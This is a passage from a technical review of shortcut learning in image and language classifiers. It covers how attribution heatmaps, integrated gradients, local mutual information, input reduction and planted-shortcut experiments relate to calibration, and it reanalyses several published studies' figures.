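Researchers use attribution methods to look directly for cues like those that may have misled T5 on HANS. In an early demonstration, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both recognised horses very accurately.

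### A horse classifier that read a source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score backwards through the model. Each unit divides the score it receives among its inputs according to how much they contributed, until every pixel has a score. The pixel scores add up to the original output score, and a heatmap displays them over the image.

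The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened this classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the tag than its heatmaps, which only suggested where to look.

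The dataset had been in use for almost a decade before anyone noticed the tags. Horse photographs in the test set had them too, so the shortcut raised test accuracy. Researchers call this kind of success "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse relied on the questioners' facial expressions and failed when it could not see them.

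Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar ones automatically. The Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps fell into four groups: horse and rider, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The same analysis showed that the neural network partly identified aeroplanes from the padding the researchers had added to make images square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane images. They had missed this when inspecting the heatmaps by hand.

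Grouping works best when a shortcut always appears in the same place, an assumption that *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out. Tags in a corner satisfy it, but a chest drain can cross different parts of an X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes a test that can only be used for shortcuts someone already suspects. Researchers train a second classifier to detect the shortcut, then check whether it and the original model rank image regions similarly by importance.

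Heatmaps also depend on the attribution method. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play Breakout, a game in which a good player digs a tunnel through a wall of bricks. Relevance propagation assigned the tunnel growing importance as training progressed. For the same networks, the plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a pixel changes, assigned the tunnel none.

### Integrated gradients

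A plain gradient can be uninformative when a model is very confident. At a probability of 99%, the softmax curve is almost flat, so a small change to any feature has little effect. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here f is the model's output for one class, xᵢ is feature i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over points on the path, often 50.

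Suppose a model has two features and the output σ(3x₁ + x₂), where σ is the logistic function. When both features go from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.98. The gradients when both features equal 1 are only 0.05 and 0.02. Integrated gradients assigns 0.36 to the first feature and 0.12 to the second, which add up to the full rise of 0.48.

A language model represents each word as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, so the word's gradients also form a vector, which must be reduced to a single score. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) used all zeros as the baseline and scored each word by the length of its gradient vector. A length is never negative, so a word that counted against the prediction can score as high as one that supported it.

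Du and colleagues' scores are also less specific to individual words than they look. They applied the method only to the last part of the model, which takes as input the 768-number vector that BERT, a language model from Google, produces for each word. Each vector already contains information from the surrounding words, so a high score for an exclamation mark could partly reflect the word before it.

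### Local mutual information

An attribution score shows that a word influenced one prediction, but not whether the word tends to accompany a label. Du and colleagues measured that tendency with local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × ln[ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

Here p(w, y) is how often word w occurs in texts with label y, p(y | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that have that label, and p(y) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is positive when the label's share is higher among the word's occurrences than overall. Multiplying by p(w, y) gives frequent words more weight.

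The table applies the formula to an invented collection of 10,000 words, a quarter of them from world news.

| Word | Occurrences | Occurrences in world news | Share in world news | LMI with world news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1,000 | 320 | 32% | 0.0079 |
| president | 40 | 36 | 90% | 0.0046 |
| Kremlin | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.0006 |

"In" ranks highest although it is a poor clue to the topic. Du and colleagues found the same tendency in real training sets, where the highest-ranked words were typically function words, negations, punctuation and numbers, and more informative words ranked lower.

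### Flagging a prediction

The procedure that Bihani and Rayz took from Du and colleagues combines the two measures:

1. Compute integrated gradients for a prediction and keep the three highest-scoring words.
2. Rank all words in the dataset by their LMI with the predicted label and keep the top 5%.
3. Flag the prediction as shortcut-cued if a word appears on both lists.

In one of Bihani and Rayz's examples, a sentiment classifier labels "This is awesome!" as positive. Suppose integrated gradients gives "awesome" a score of 0.40, the exclamation mark 0.20, "this" 0.06 and "is" 0.04. Two of the three highest-scoring tokens, "awesome" and the exclamation mark, are also among those most associated with positive texts, so the procedure flags the prediction. Bihani and Rayz call it lexicon-cued because at least one of the matching tokens is a content word. If only the exclamation mark had matched,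 they would have called it grammar-cued.

But recognising that "awesome" expresses approval is part of judging sentiment. Bihani and Rayz acknowledge that "awesome" is a more general cue than an exclamation mark, yet both count towards the shortcut share. Their earlier survey, *Learning Shortcuts* (2024), noted that most work in this area does not separate spurious words from genuine ones. The one exception it cites used records of the words people attend to as a guide.

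The share of flagged predictions also depends on how many high-scoring words the researcher keeps. Du and colleagues reported it for BERT on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset on which Chen and colleagues trained T5, and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset:

| Words kept per prediction | Flagged on MNLI | Flagged on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 31.4% |

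Short texts raise the share further. "What do bats eat?" has five items, counting the question mark. If "what" and the question mark are on the LMI list, picking three of the five at random would flag the question 90% of the time. A high share is therefore evidence of shortcut learning only if it exceeds what random picks would produce.

Du and colleagues also used the flag to reduce overconfidence during training. They gave each training example a shortcut degree b between 0 and 1, which is higher if the procedure flags the example and if its attributions after one pass through the data already resemble the final ones. They then trained a new model partly on softened versions of the first model's probabilities:

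sⱼ = pⱼ^(1−b) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−b)

This is the same as temperature scaling with a separate temperature of 1/(1 − b) for each example. With b = 0.5, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. Du and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy on datasets without the usual shortcuts and preserved it on familiar data. These results support their view that shortcuts and overconfidence are connected, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the new model's confidence was better calibrated.

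### Five models on eight text tasks

In December 2024, Bihani and Rayz applied the procedure to five language models: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART. They fine-tuned each on eight classification tasks and averaged the results over five runs. Across the 40 combinations of model and task, the shortcut share ranged from 51% for ALBERT on grammaticality judgments to 97% for BERT on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they require.

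Their main claim is that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts. They describe BERT and RoBERTa as better calibrated but more reliant on shortcuts, and DeBERTa and BART as the reverse. Averages calculated from their full results do not show this pattern:

| Model | Shortcut share, all eight tasks | ECE, all eight tasks | Shortcut share, four multi-class tasks | ECE, four multi-class tasks |
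|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 79.6% | 0.198 | 83.1% | 0.033 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4% | 0.171 | 81.1% | 0.065 |
| ALBERT | 82.2% | 0.186 | 87.5% | 0.045 |
| DeBERTa | 82.8% | 0.210 | 85.5% | 0.040 |
| BERT | 84.4% | 0.196 | 88.2% | 0.128 |

RoBERTa had the lowest average ECE and also a lower shortcut share than DeBERTa. Results on the individual tasks are no clearer. On AG News, the news-topic dataset, all five models had an ECE of 0.01, so their ECEs don't differ enough to compare. Among the other seven tasks, models with more flagged predictions tended to have a lower ECE on three, as claimed, and a higher ECE on four. Five models are in any case too few to establish a trend.

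The claim rests partly on a "trade-off" score, which divides a model's F1 by its shortcut share. F1 combines how many of a model's detections are right with how many real cases it finds. Bihani and Rayz interpret a low trade-off score as heavy reliance on shortcuts, but poor performance lowers it too. In detecting irony in tweets, RoBERTa had a lower trade-off score than DeBERTa (0.40 compared with 0.75), even though its shortcut share was also slightly lower (84% compared with 86%). Its score was lower because its F1 was about 34, compared with about 65 for DeBERTa.

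The weaker claim that a low ECE can accompany a high shortcut share does hold. The AG News results are an example, and Kina and Petersen's account of group base rates explains how a shortcut can produce calibrated probabilities. It is less certain that the AG News models learned shortcuts in the harmful sense. DeBERTa's F1 on this dataset was 94.99, and the procedure flagged 96.5% of its predictions. If its accuracy was also about 95%, at least 91% of its predictions were both flagged and correct. Because the procedure flagged nearly every prediction, its flags can't be used to tell a bad decision rule from a good one.

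The errors provide some evidence that the models overused genuine cues. One model classified a story about US relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news. Another took "What do bats eat?" as a request for a description, when the answer is an entity. Bihani and Rayz attribute both mistakes to words that usually accompany other labels, but they would have to compare error rates with and without such words to show that the words cause mistakes in general.

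Two models with nearly the same accuracy and calibration can depend on different kinds of words, which a calibration score doesn't measure. DeBERTa had an F1 of 94.99 and an ECE of 0.01 on AG News, and an F1 of 94.06 and an ECE of 0.03 on TREC. The flagged words were more often topic words on AG News, and more often question words and punctuation on TREC.

Bihani and Rayz also found that DeBERTa was underconfident in many cases on TREC. They argue that ECE does not penalise correct predictions made with too little confidence, but ECE counts underconfidence as much as overconfidence. An ECE of 0.03 therefore means that the underconfident bins had small gaps between confidence and accuracy or contained few predictions.

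### Implausible calibration errors on two-class tasks

Some of the ECE values are difficult to reconcile with the models' performance. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the five models had an F1 between 90 and 95 but an ECE between 0.44 and 0.47. A model that is right about 95% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 5 points on average. If DeBERTa, with an ECE of 0.47, were underconfident throughout, its average confidence would be about 0.95 − 0.47 = 0.48, but confidence in the chosen class can't be below 0.5 when there are only two classes. The remaining possibility is a model that is close to 50% confident when right and close to certain when wrong, which would be very unusual.

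More likely, the calculation used the probability of the positive class as the confidence for every prediction, including negative ones. Suppose a calibrated model is 95% confident in every answer and predicts "negative" for half of the cases. Its positive-class probability for that half is 0.05, but its accuracy there is 0.95, a gap of 0.90. The other half has no gap, so the calculation gives an ECE of 0.45 even though the true calibration error is zero.

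This is an inference from the published numbers, not something that Bihani and Rayz report. Three patterns in their results are consistent with it:

- All four two-class tasks have high ECEs, from 0.11 to 0.48. On the multi-class tasks, every value is 0.11 or lower except BERT's 0.39 on TREC.
- On SST-2, DeBERTa had both the highest F1 and the highest ECE. The mistaken calculation would produce this, since it gives higher values to models that are more accurate and more confident.
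- On the irony task, the order of the five models by ECE is exactly their order by F1.

If the inference is correct, the two-class results can't be used to compare calibration. Of the four multi-class tasks, AG News has no differences in ECE, and only the sentiment task follows the claimed pattern. On TREC and an emotion recognition task, a higher shortcut share was associated with a higher ECE.

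### Shortcut shares after unlearning

Shukla and Modi (2026) tested the same idea on a generative language model in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, a study of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining from scratch. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, and then tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, a model could only have learned about them from TOFU.

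The tests used four-option multiple-choice questions. Shukla and Modi kept the ten highest-scoring words for each prediction, up from three in the earlier study, and flagged the prediction if any of them was among the top 5% by LMI. They compared four unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted questions. As a control, they trained a model from scratch on only the remaining authors. The table gives results for questions about the authors that the models should still know.

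| Version | Accuracy, 10% removed | ECE after removing 1%, 5%, 10% | Shortcut share after removing 1%, 5%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.6% | 0.519, 0.523, 0.516 | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Fine-tuned on all authors | 69.4% | 0.040, 0.040, 0.039 | 85%, 85%, 85% |
| Control, remaining authors only | 63.9% | 0.047, 0.032, 0.038 | 87.5%, 92.5%, 90% |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 0.032, 0.108, 0.209 | 87.5%, 90%, 92.5% |
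| Gradient difference | 47.6% | 0.026, 0.100, 0.133 | 85%, 87.5%, 92.5% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 52.7% | 0.029, 0.083, 0.101 | 85%, 90%, 92.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 48.3% | 0.033, 0.046, 0.052 | 85%, 87.5%, 92.5% |

(The first two versions did not undergo unlearning. Their three values come from the questions that remain after each removal.)

The table only partly supports the abstract's claim that the unlearned models kept a similarly low calibration error while relying more on correlated words. With 1% of authors removed, calibration stayed good, but the shortcut share rose for only one of the four methods. With 10% removed, the share rose by 7.5 points for every method, but ECE also rose to at least 0.10 for three of them. Only direct preference optimisation combined a fairly low ECE with a clear rise in the shortcut share, and its accuracy fell by 21 points.

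The share of flagged predictions also rose in the control, which never went through unlearning. With 5% of authors removed, the control had a higher share than every unlearned model, so fitting the model to fewer authors could explain most of the increase. Even before fine-tuning, when the model had no information about the authors and was close to guessing, the procedure flagged 80% of its predictions. Most of the share therefore can't come from anything the model learned from TOFU.

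Shukla and Modi give no sample size for these shares, but each seems to come from only 40 examples. All 42 shares they report, including those for the removed authors, are multiples of 2.5 points, which is what 40 examples would produce. Accuracy on the smallest set of removed authors also moves in steps of 2.5 points, so that set probably has 40 questions. Accuracy on the larger sets takes much finer values, but the shares still move in steps of 2.5.

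The rise from 85% to 92.5% is a rise from 34 flagged predictions to 37 out of 40. The standard error of the difference between two independent samples of this size is about 7 points, roughly as large as the rise. Using the same 40 questions for both models would make the comparison more precise, but even if three predictions became flagged and none stopped being flagged, a result at least this one-sided would occur by chance one time in four. Agreement between the four methods adds little evidence, because all of them started from the same fine-tuned model.

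Small samples affect the ECEs for the removed authors too. The model fine-tuned on all authors had an ECE of 0.174 on the smallest set of removed authors and 0.040 on the rest, although it had trained on both. A perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of roughly 0.15 on 40 questions spread over the bins. The ECE of 0.174 rose to 0.298 with the finest bins Shukla and Modi tried.

In response to the objection about genuine words such as "awesome", Shukla and Modi write that a flag is only partial evidence and that their finding depends on how the shortcut share changes between versions of the model. They also report that other cut-offs moved all the shares in the same direction and kept their order. Their answer is reasonable, because legitimately useful words should raise the share by a similar amount in each version, but it doesn't address the small sample or the rise in the control.

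The choice of label raises another problem. Shukla and Modi shuffled the four options at random and seem to have used the correct option's position as the label for LMI. If so, any association between a question word and option A would be due to chance, and fine-tuning on TOFU would not have taught the model a lasting connection between them.

Their examples illustrate the problem. One question asks how an author's family background influenced his writing about parenting. The model answered correctly, and the procedure flagged "does" and "about". The example lists attribution scores only for the flagged words, so readers can't tell whether the author's name or "parenting" had a larger effect than those words. In another example, the question asks why an author is known for humour, and only the correct option uses the word "humour". The procedure flagged "for", although matching "humour" would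 be a real shortcut, because a model could use it to guess the answer without knowing anything about the author.

### Explanations that depend on calibration

Both studies use attributions to examine models whose calibration they also measure, but attributions can depend on calibration. Perturbation-based methods hide parts of an input, for instance by blurring a region of an image, and record how the model's probabilities change. These altered inputs differ from the training data, so the probabilities may be far less reliable on them than on ordinary inputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) showed how this distorts the attributions.

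They define the predictive power of a set of features as the reduction in average cross-entropy loss when the model can see those features instead of an input with everything hidden. They then prove that

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

Baseline bias is the difference between the model's prediction when the whole input is hidden and the true base rates. Information is how much the model's output reveals about the label when the model is given only the chosen features. The calibration error is also computed on these partly hidden inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the absolute gap in ECE.

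In the chest-drain example, 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without are ill. Suppose the model predicts the base rate of 50% when all its inputs are hidden, so that the baseline bias is zero. The drain provides 0.131 units of information about the illness. If the model sees only the drain and reports probabilities of 75% and 25%, the drain's predictive power is 0.131. If it reports 95% and 5% instead, a calibration error of 0.225 lowers the drain's predictive power to −0.094. The drain could therefore seem unhelpful to an overconfident model, even though it determines the model's predictions.

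Decker and colleagues measured the calibration of a range of models on altered inputs. The table gives the largest calibration error at any level of alteration for four ImageNet classifiers, with parts of the images replaced by zeros.

| Classifier | No recalibration | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
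| Vision Transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling made the Vision Transformer worse because the researchers fitted the temperature on complete images, and the best temperature for complete images was wrong for images with parts missing. A model can therefore pass a calibration check on its normal test set and still produce misleading explanations.

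Decker and colleagues propose a repair called ReCalX, which groups altered inputs by the share of features hidden and fits a separate temperature for each group. They fitted each temperature on 200 validation examples, with ten alterations of each. When computing an explanation, ReCalX applies the temperature that matches the share of hidden features. In the drain example, a temperature of about 2.7 would turn 95% and 5% back into 75% and 25% and restore the predictive power to 0.131.

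ReCalX made explanations more stable in every combination of model and method that Decker and colleagues tested. For LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered inputs, average sensitivity to tiny changes in the image fell from 1.50 to 1.16 on the Vision Transformer. A stable explanation can still be wrong, so the researchers also removed the features ranked most important and retrained the model without them. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original ranking.

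Retraining is a good test of whether a ranking finds features that matter for performance, but a poor test of whether it finds shortcuts the original model used. If a researcher removed the source tags and retrained the horse classifier, it could learn to recognise the horses themselves. The loss might barely increase, and the tags would look unimportant even though the original classifier relied on them.

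The theoretical support is also weaker for individual predictions than for averages over a dataset. Decker and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much miscalibration can change the explanation of a single prediction. At 95% certainty, the limit on the mean squared difference is at least 4.9, even with no calibration error. Shapley values average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. Each value lies between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference cannot exceed 4. The limit therefore rules nothing out, and the case for recalibrating individual explanations depends on the experiments.

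Decker and colleagues leave gradient-based methods to future work, so their results do not directly show that integrated gradients has the same weakness. But this method evaluates the model at points between a blank baseline and the real input, which are also unlike the training data. If miscalibration at those points affects the word scores, two models could get different shortcut shares because their calibration differs, even if they rely on the same words. Studies that compare ECE with shortcut shares would need to rule this out before treating a correlation between the two as evidence about shortcut learning.

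## Experiments that change the inputs or plant a known shortcut

Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of a horse photograph, and the model's prediction changed. That change was better evidence that the model relied on the tag than the heatmap that had drawn attention to it. Other researchers have run this kind of test systematically. Some alter a trained model's inputs and record how its answer or confidence changes. Others plant a shortcut in the training data, so they know the correct explanation before they test any method for finding it.

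### Input reduction

Input reduction looks for a small part of an input on which a model still gives its original answer. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, use this version for text:

1. Record the label that the model predicts for the full text.
2. Measure how strongly the loss responds to each token, using the length of the gradient for that token's embedding, and delete the token with the weakest response.
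3. Run the model on the shorter text. If the label is the same, return to step 2. If the label has changed or nothing remains, put the last token back and stop.

The task was fact verification, in which a model decides whether a passage of evidence supports or refutes a claim. The procedure shortens only the claim. In one example, the evidence is a news report that the Raspberry Pi Foundation was making more circuit boards to help supply ventilator manufacturers. The claim is "Raspberry pi about to avoid ventilators for coronavirus victims", which the model rejected with 99.9% confidence. The word "avoid" makes the claim false. When the eighth deletion removed it, confidence fell from 98.9% to 98.6%. After ten deletions, only the pieces "ators for av irus" remained, and the model still rejected them with 98.9% confidence.

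### Image classifiers on 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran a similar search on images. For CIFAR-10, they blanked out one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the network's confidence in its answer. The last 5% of the pixels, about 50 out of 1,024, formed the fragment. Removing pixels one at a time from an ImageNet picture with 89,401 pixels would take about four billion runs of the network, so they used gradients to remove 100 at a time.

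| Network | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy on selected 5% | Accuracy on random 5% | Change in average confidence, full images to selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | +3.5 points |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | +1.6 points |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | +1.2 points |

Four people tried to classify fragments of 100 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see complete CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network makes a confident prediction from parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

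On ImageNet, one network needed an average of 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the border. In an image of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and in an image of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

The accuracy on selected fragments is largely to be expected, because the search keeps pixels that preserve the network's original answer, right or wrong. It is more surprising that so few pixels are enough. But a fragment that is sufficient by itself may not determine the answer on the complete image, which can contain several sufficient fragments. Fragments are also unlike anything in the training data, and Decker and colleagues found that confidence can be badly wrong on images with missing parts even when it is well calibrated on complete ones.

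### Fragments and calibrated models

Overconfidence is an obvious explanation for these results. Feng and colleagues, who found the same behaviour in language models in 2018, thought it was the main cause. If they were right, better calibration should make the fragments longer.

Carter and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their networks, which cut ResNet20's ECE from 3.9% to 0.9%. The image fragments needed for 99% confidence grew slightly but remained far too small for people to recognise.

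Kruengkrai and Yamagishi tested the explanation more directly by training the language model RoBERTa with several different losses. One of them, the confidence penalty, is

loss = cross-entropy − β × H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when they are equal, and β is a small number the researcher chooses. Spreading the probability more evenly therefore lowers the loss. A second loss, proposed in the paper, combines this penalty with label smoothing, which trains the model on slightly softened labels. The table compares ordinary training with the best-calibrated alternative on each dataset.

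| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average length of reduced claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Fact | Ordinary | 82.7% | 15.2% | 5.8 tokens |
| COVID-Fact | Combined penalty | 84.2% | 6.6% | 5.2 tokens |
| FEVER | Ordinary | 96.2% | 2.4% | 4.1 tokens |
| FEVER | Confidence penalty | 96.2% | 1.5% | 3.7 tokens |
| VitaminC | Ordinary | 94.2% | 4.0% | 2.4 tokens |
| VitaminC | Combined penalty | 94.0% | 1.7% | 2.3 tokens |

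Better calibration came with slightly shorter fragments. On FEVER and VitaminC, all the models were also slightly underconfident in the top confidence bin, which held most of their predictions. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that overconfidence can't be the only cause.

The lengths alone don't prove this, because the procedure continues until the label changes, even if confidence has already fallen very low. Better evidence is that the ordinary model had an accuracy of 96.2% and an ECE of 6.3% on reduced FEVER claims. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 89.9%. A model that was well calibrated on complete claims therefore still had an average confidence of about 90% or more on fragments of about four tokens.

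Some of these confident answers may be reasonable. On COVID-Fact, refuted claims shrank from an average of 20.5 tokens to 3.1, but supported claims shrank only from 19.7 to 11.9. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi attribute such differences to the way people build these datasets, which is to edit true claims into false ones. The edits can leave traces that a model learns to detect. But evidence also can't support a fragment that asserts nothing, so even a model that had learned the task might never answer "supported" for one. In FEVER, claims with a third label, "not enough information", shrank to 1.9 tokens, and that label is arguably correct for a two-token fragment.

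### Whether the fragments carry real signal

A fragment that means nothing to a person may still predict the label on new data, in which case high confidence in it isn't a calibration error. Carter and colleagues tested this by training new networks from scratch on only the selected 5% of each training image. A new ResNet18 was 95.0% accurate on the selected pixels of test images, almost the same as with complete images. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi ran the equivalent test on FEVER and got 94.1% accuracy from reduced claims and 79.4% from random tokens. Both studies conclude that the fragments contain valid statistical patterns.

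However, the fragments also contain information from the selection itself. The first network's prediction determines which pixels stay, so a new network might recover that prediction from the choice of pixels. Carter and colleagues trained some networks on fragments that a different network had selected, and the results suggest that this happened:

| Network that selected the fragments | New network | New network's accuracy on fragments | Same design trained on full images |
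|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| ResNet20 | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| VGG16 | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

ResNet20 was more accurate with the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected than with all of them. Deleting pixels can't add information about the object, so the gain must come from which pixels were kept. In five of the six pairings tested, the accuracy of the network trained on the fragments was closer to that of the network that selected them than to its own usual accuracy. The exception was ResNet20 trained on VGG16's fragments.

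Random fragments avoid this problem because no network selects them. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five times chance. Sparse pixels therefore carry signal, but probably much less than the 95% figure implies. The random-token test on text is harder to interpret because each random fragment had the same length as the reduced claim it replaced. Those lengths differ between labels, so a model could partly infer the label from the length.

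Kruengkrai and Yamagishi also applied the confidence penalty to the reduced claims instead of the full ones, which trains the model to be less confident on fragments. In COVID-Fact, each false claim differs from a true one in a single word, so the effect can be checked by measuring how often that word survives reduction. With the ordinary penalty, the word survived in 38% of correct predictions, and ECE was 7.3%. With the penalty on fragments, the word survived in 60%, but ECE rose to 13.5%. The better-calibrated model was therefore less likely to depend on the word that determines whether the claim is true.

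The improvement did not extend to every loss. Applying the combined penalty to fragments produced the longest reduced claims, at 7.2 tokens, but only 36.5% of them kept the decisive word, so longer fragments are not always more meaningful.

Fragment size may also help identify mistakes. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient fragments than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold. Based on confidence alone, the misclassified images should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold, because the networks were less confident on them. Removing a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing made the fragments larger. It also raised ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 points.

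### Changing the order of the options

Deleting parts of an input can leave something that no longer makes sense. Reordering the options in a prompt doesn't change its meaning, so any change in the answer is easier to interpret.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on short stories with a random event. In one, someone draws a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply the marble's colour. Neither colour is a right or wrong answer, so calibration here means agreement with the numbers in the prompt. The correct probability of "red" is 99/197, or about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it a probability of 99.7%.

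A single prompt can't show why a model prefers red. The model could be choosing the larger number, the second option or the word "red". Lovering and colleagues combined five wordings, 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colours to make 165,000 prompts. The first number was larger in half of the cases, so a preference for the larger number could be distinguished from a preference for the first option.

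GPT-4o-mini's behaviour depended on both the words and their order. When purple came first and white second, it put most of the probability on purple in all 100 cases, regardless of the numbers. When white came first, it tended to choose the larger number. Llama-3.1-8B often chose the second option. Even so, the GPT models chose the larger number more often than they followed any other simple rule.

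Lovering and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, with 0 as the ideal. On the marble questions, the best of the 12 models scored 0.30, which is worse than random probabilities (0.27) and always giving 70% to the larger number (0.15). The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't describe current systems.

Choosing the larger number and choosing the first option are different faults. The larger number is the best guess at the right colour, and rewarding only correct answers would push a model towards near-certainty in that guess. Temperature scaling could lower 99.7% towards 50%, but it would not correct a preference for the first option, because it never changes which option has the highest probability. Running the same prompt with the options reversed would reveal that preference.

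### Confidence adjusted for distraction

*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, June 2026) adds misleading cues to a prompt, checks whether the answer changes, and uses the model's instability to correct its confidence. A cue can be an assertion (for example, that Wikipedia gives a different answer), a question about whether another answer could be right, or a false statement inside the text that the model has to classify.

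For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer and its confidence, p.
2. For each label that the model did not choose, add one or more cues that favour that label, and ask again.
3. Calculate the prediction instability μ by adding up the confidences of the answers that changed and dividing by the number of distracted prompts.
4. Calculate the confidence instability δ, the absolute difference between p and the average confidence under distraction.
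5. Combine them into a reliability score, λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rescale λ to run from 0 to 10.
6. Multiply p by 1 / (1 + exp(−β(λ − α))). The numbers α and β come from minimising the Brier score on separate labelled data.

Suppose a model gives two answers, each with 95% confidence, and is then tested with two distractions. The first answer changes under one distraction, with 80% confidence in the new answer, and stays the same under the other, with 90% confidence. Its μ is 0.40 and its δ is 0.10, so λ is 6 before rescaling. The second answer stays the same under both, with 93% and 95% confidence. Its μ is 0 and its δ is 0.01, so λ is 100. The second answer therefore keeps more of its confidence. Temperature scaling can't distinguish the two answers this way because it uses only the model's original output.

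Jawad and Caragea report that the method lowered average ECE from 23% to 7% across six models and seven classification datasets. They also found that answers with a μ of 0.2 or less were often more than 80% or 90% accurate and that accuracy dropped sharply as μ rose, which supports the idea that unstable answers are more likely to be wrong.

The formula's multiplier is always below 1, so the method can only lower confidence and can't correct underconfidence. It could also fail with verbalized confidence, which is often a round number. If a model outputs "95%" every time, δ is exactly zero. With the suggested ε of 10⁻¹⁰, λ is then about 500 million before rescaling, even if the model changes its answer under every distraction, while the stable answer in the example above would score only 100.

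The distractions can also alter the task. Jawad and Caragea give a model two sentences, ask whether the second follows from the first, and add "This sentence contradicts the premise" to the second. A careful reader might also change their answer, because the second sentence now makes an additional claim.

Giving stable answers under distraction is also weak evidence that a model learned its task. A classifier that recognises horses by a source tag would give the same answer under any distraction that didn't change the tag.

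### Planting a shortcut on purpose

In all of these experiments, researchers had to infer what the model was relying on. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on images with planted shortcuts, then tested whether explanation methods could find them. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, classifying knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. In each experiment, the shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, which appeared in the training images of one class.

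Putting a cue in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. They then counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class, and considered a model reliant on the cue if more than 85% of predictions switched. The comparison models' predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

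They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Attribution methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (a version that passes only positive signals backwards).
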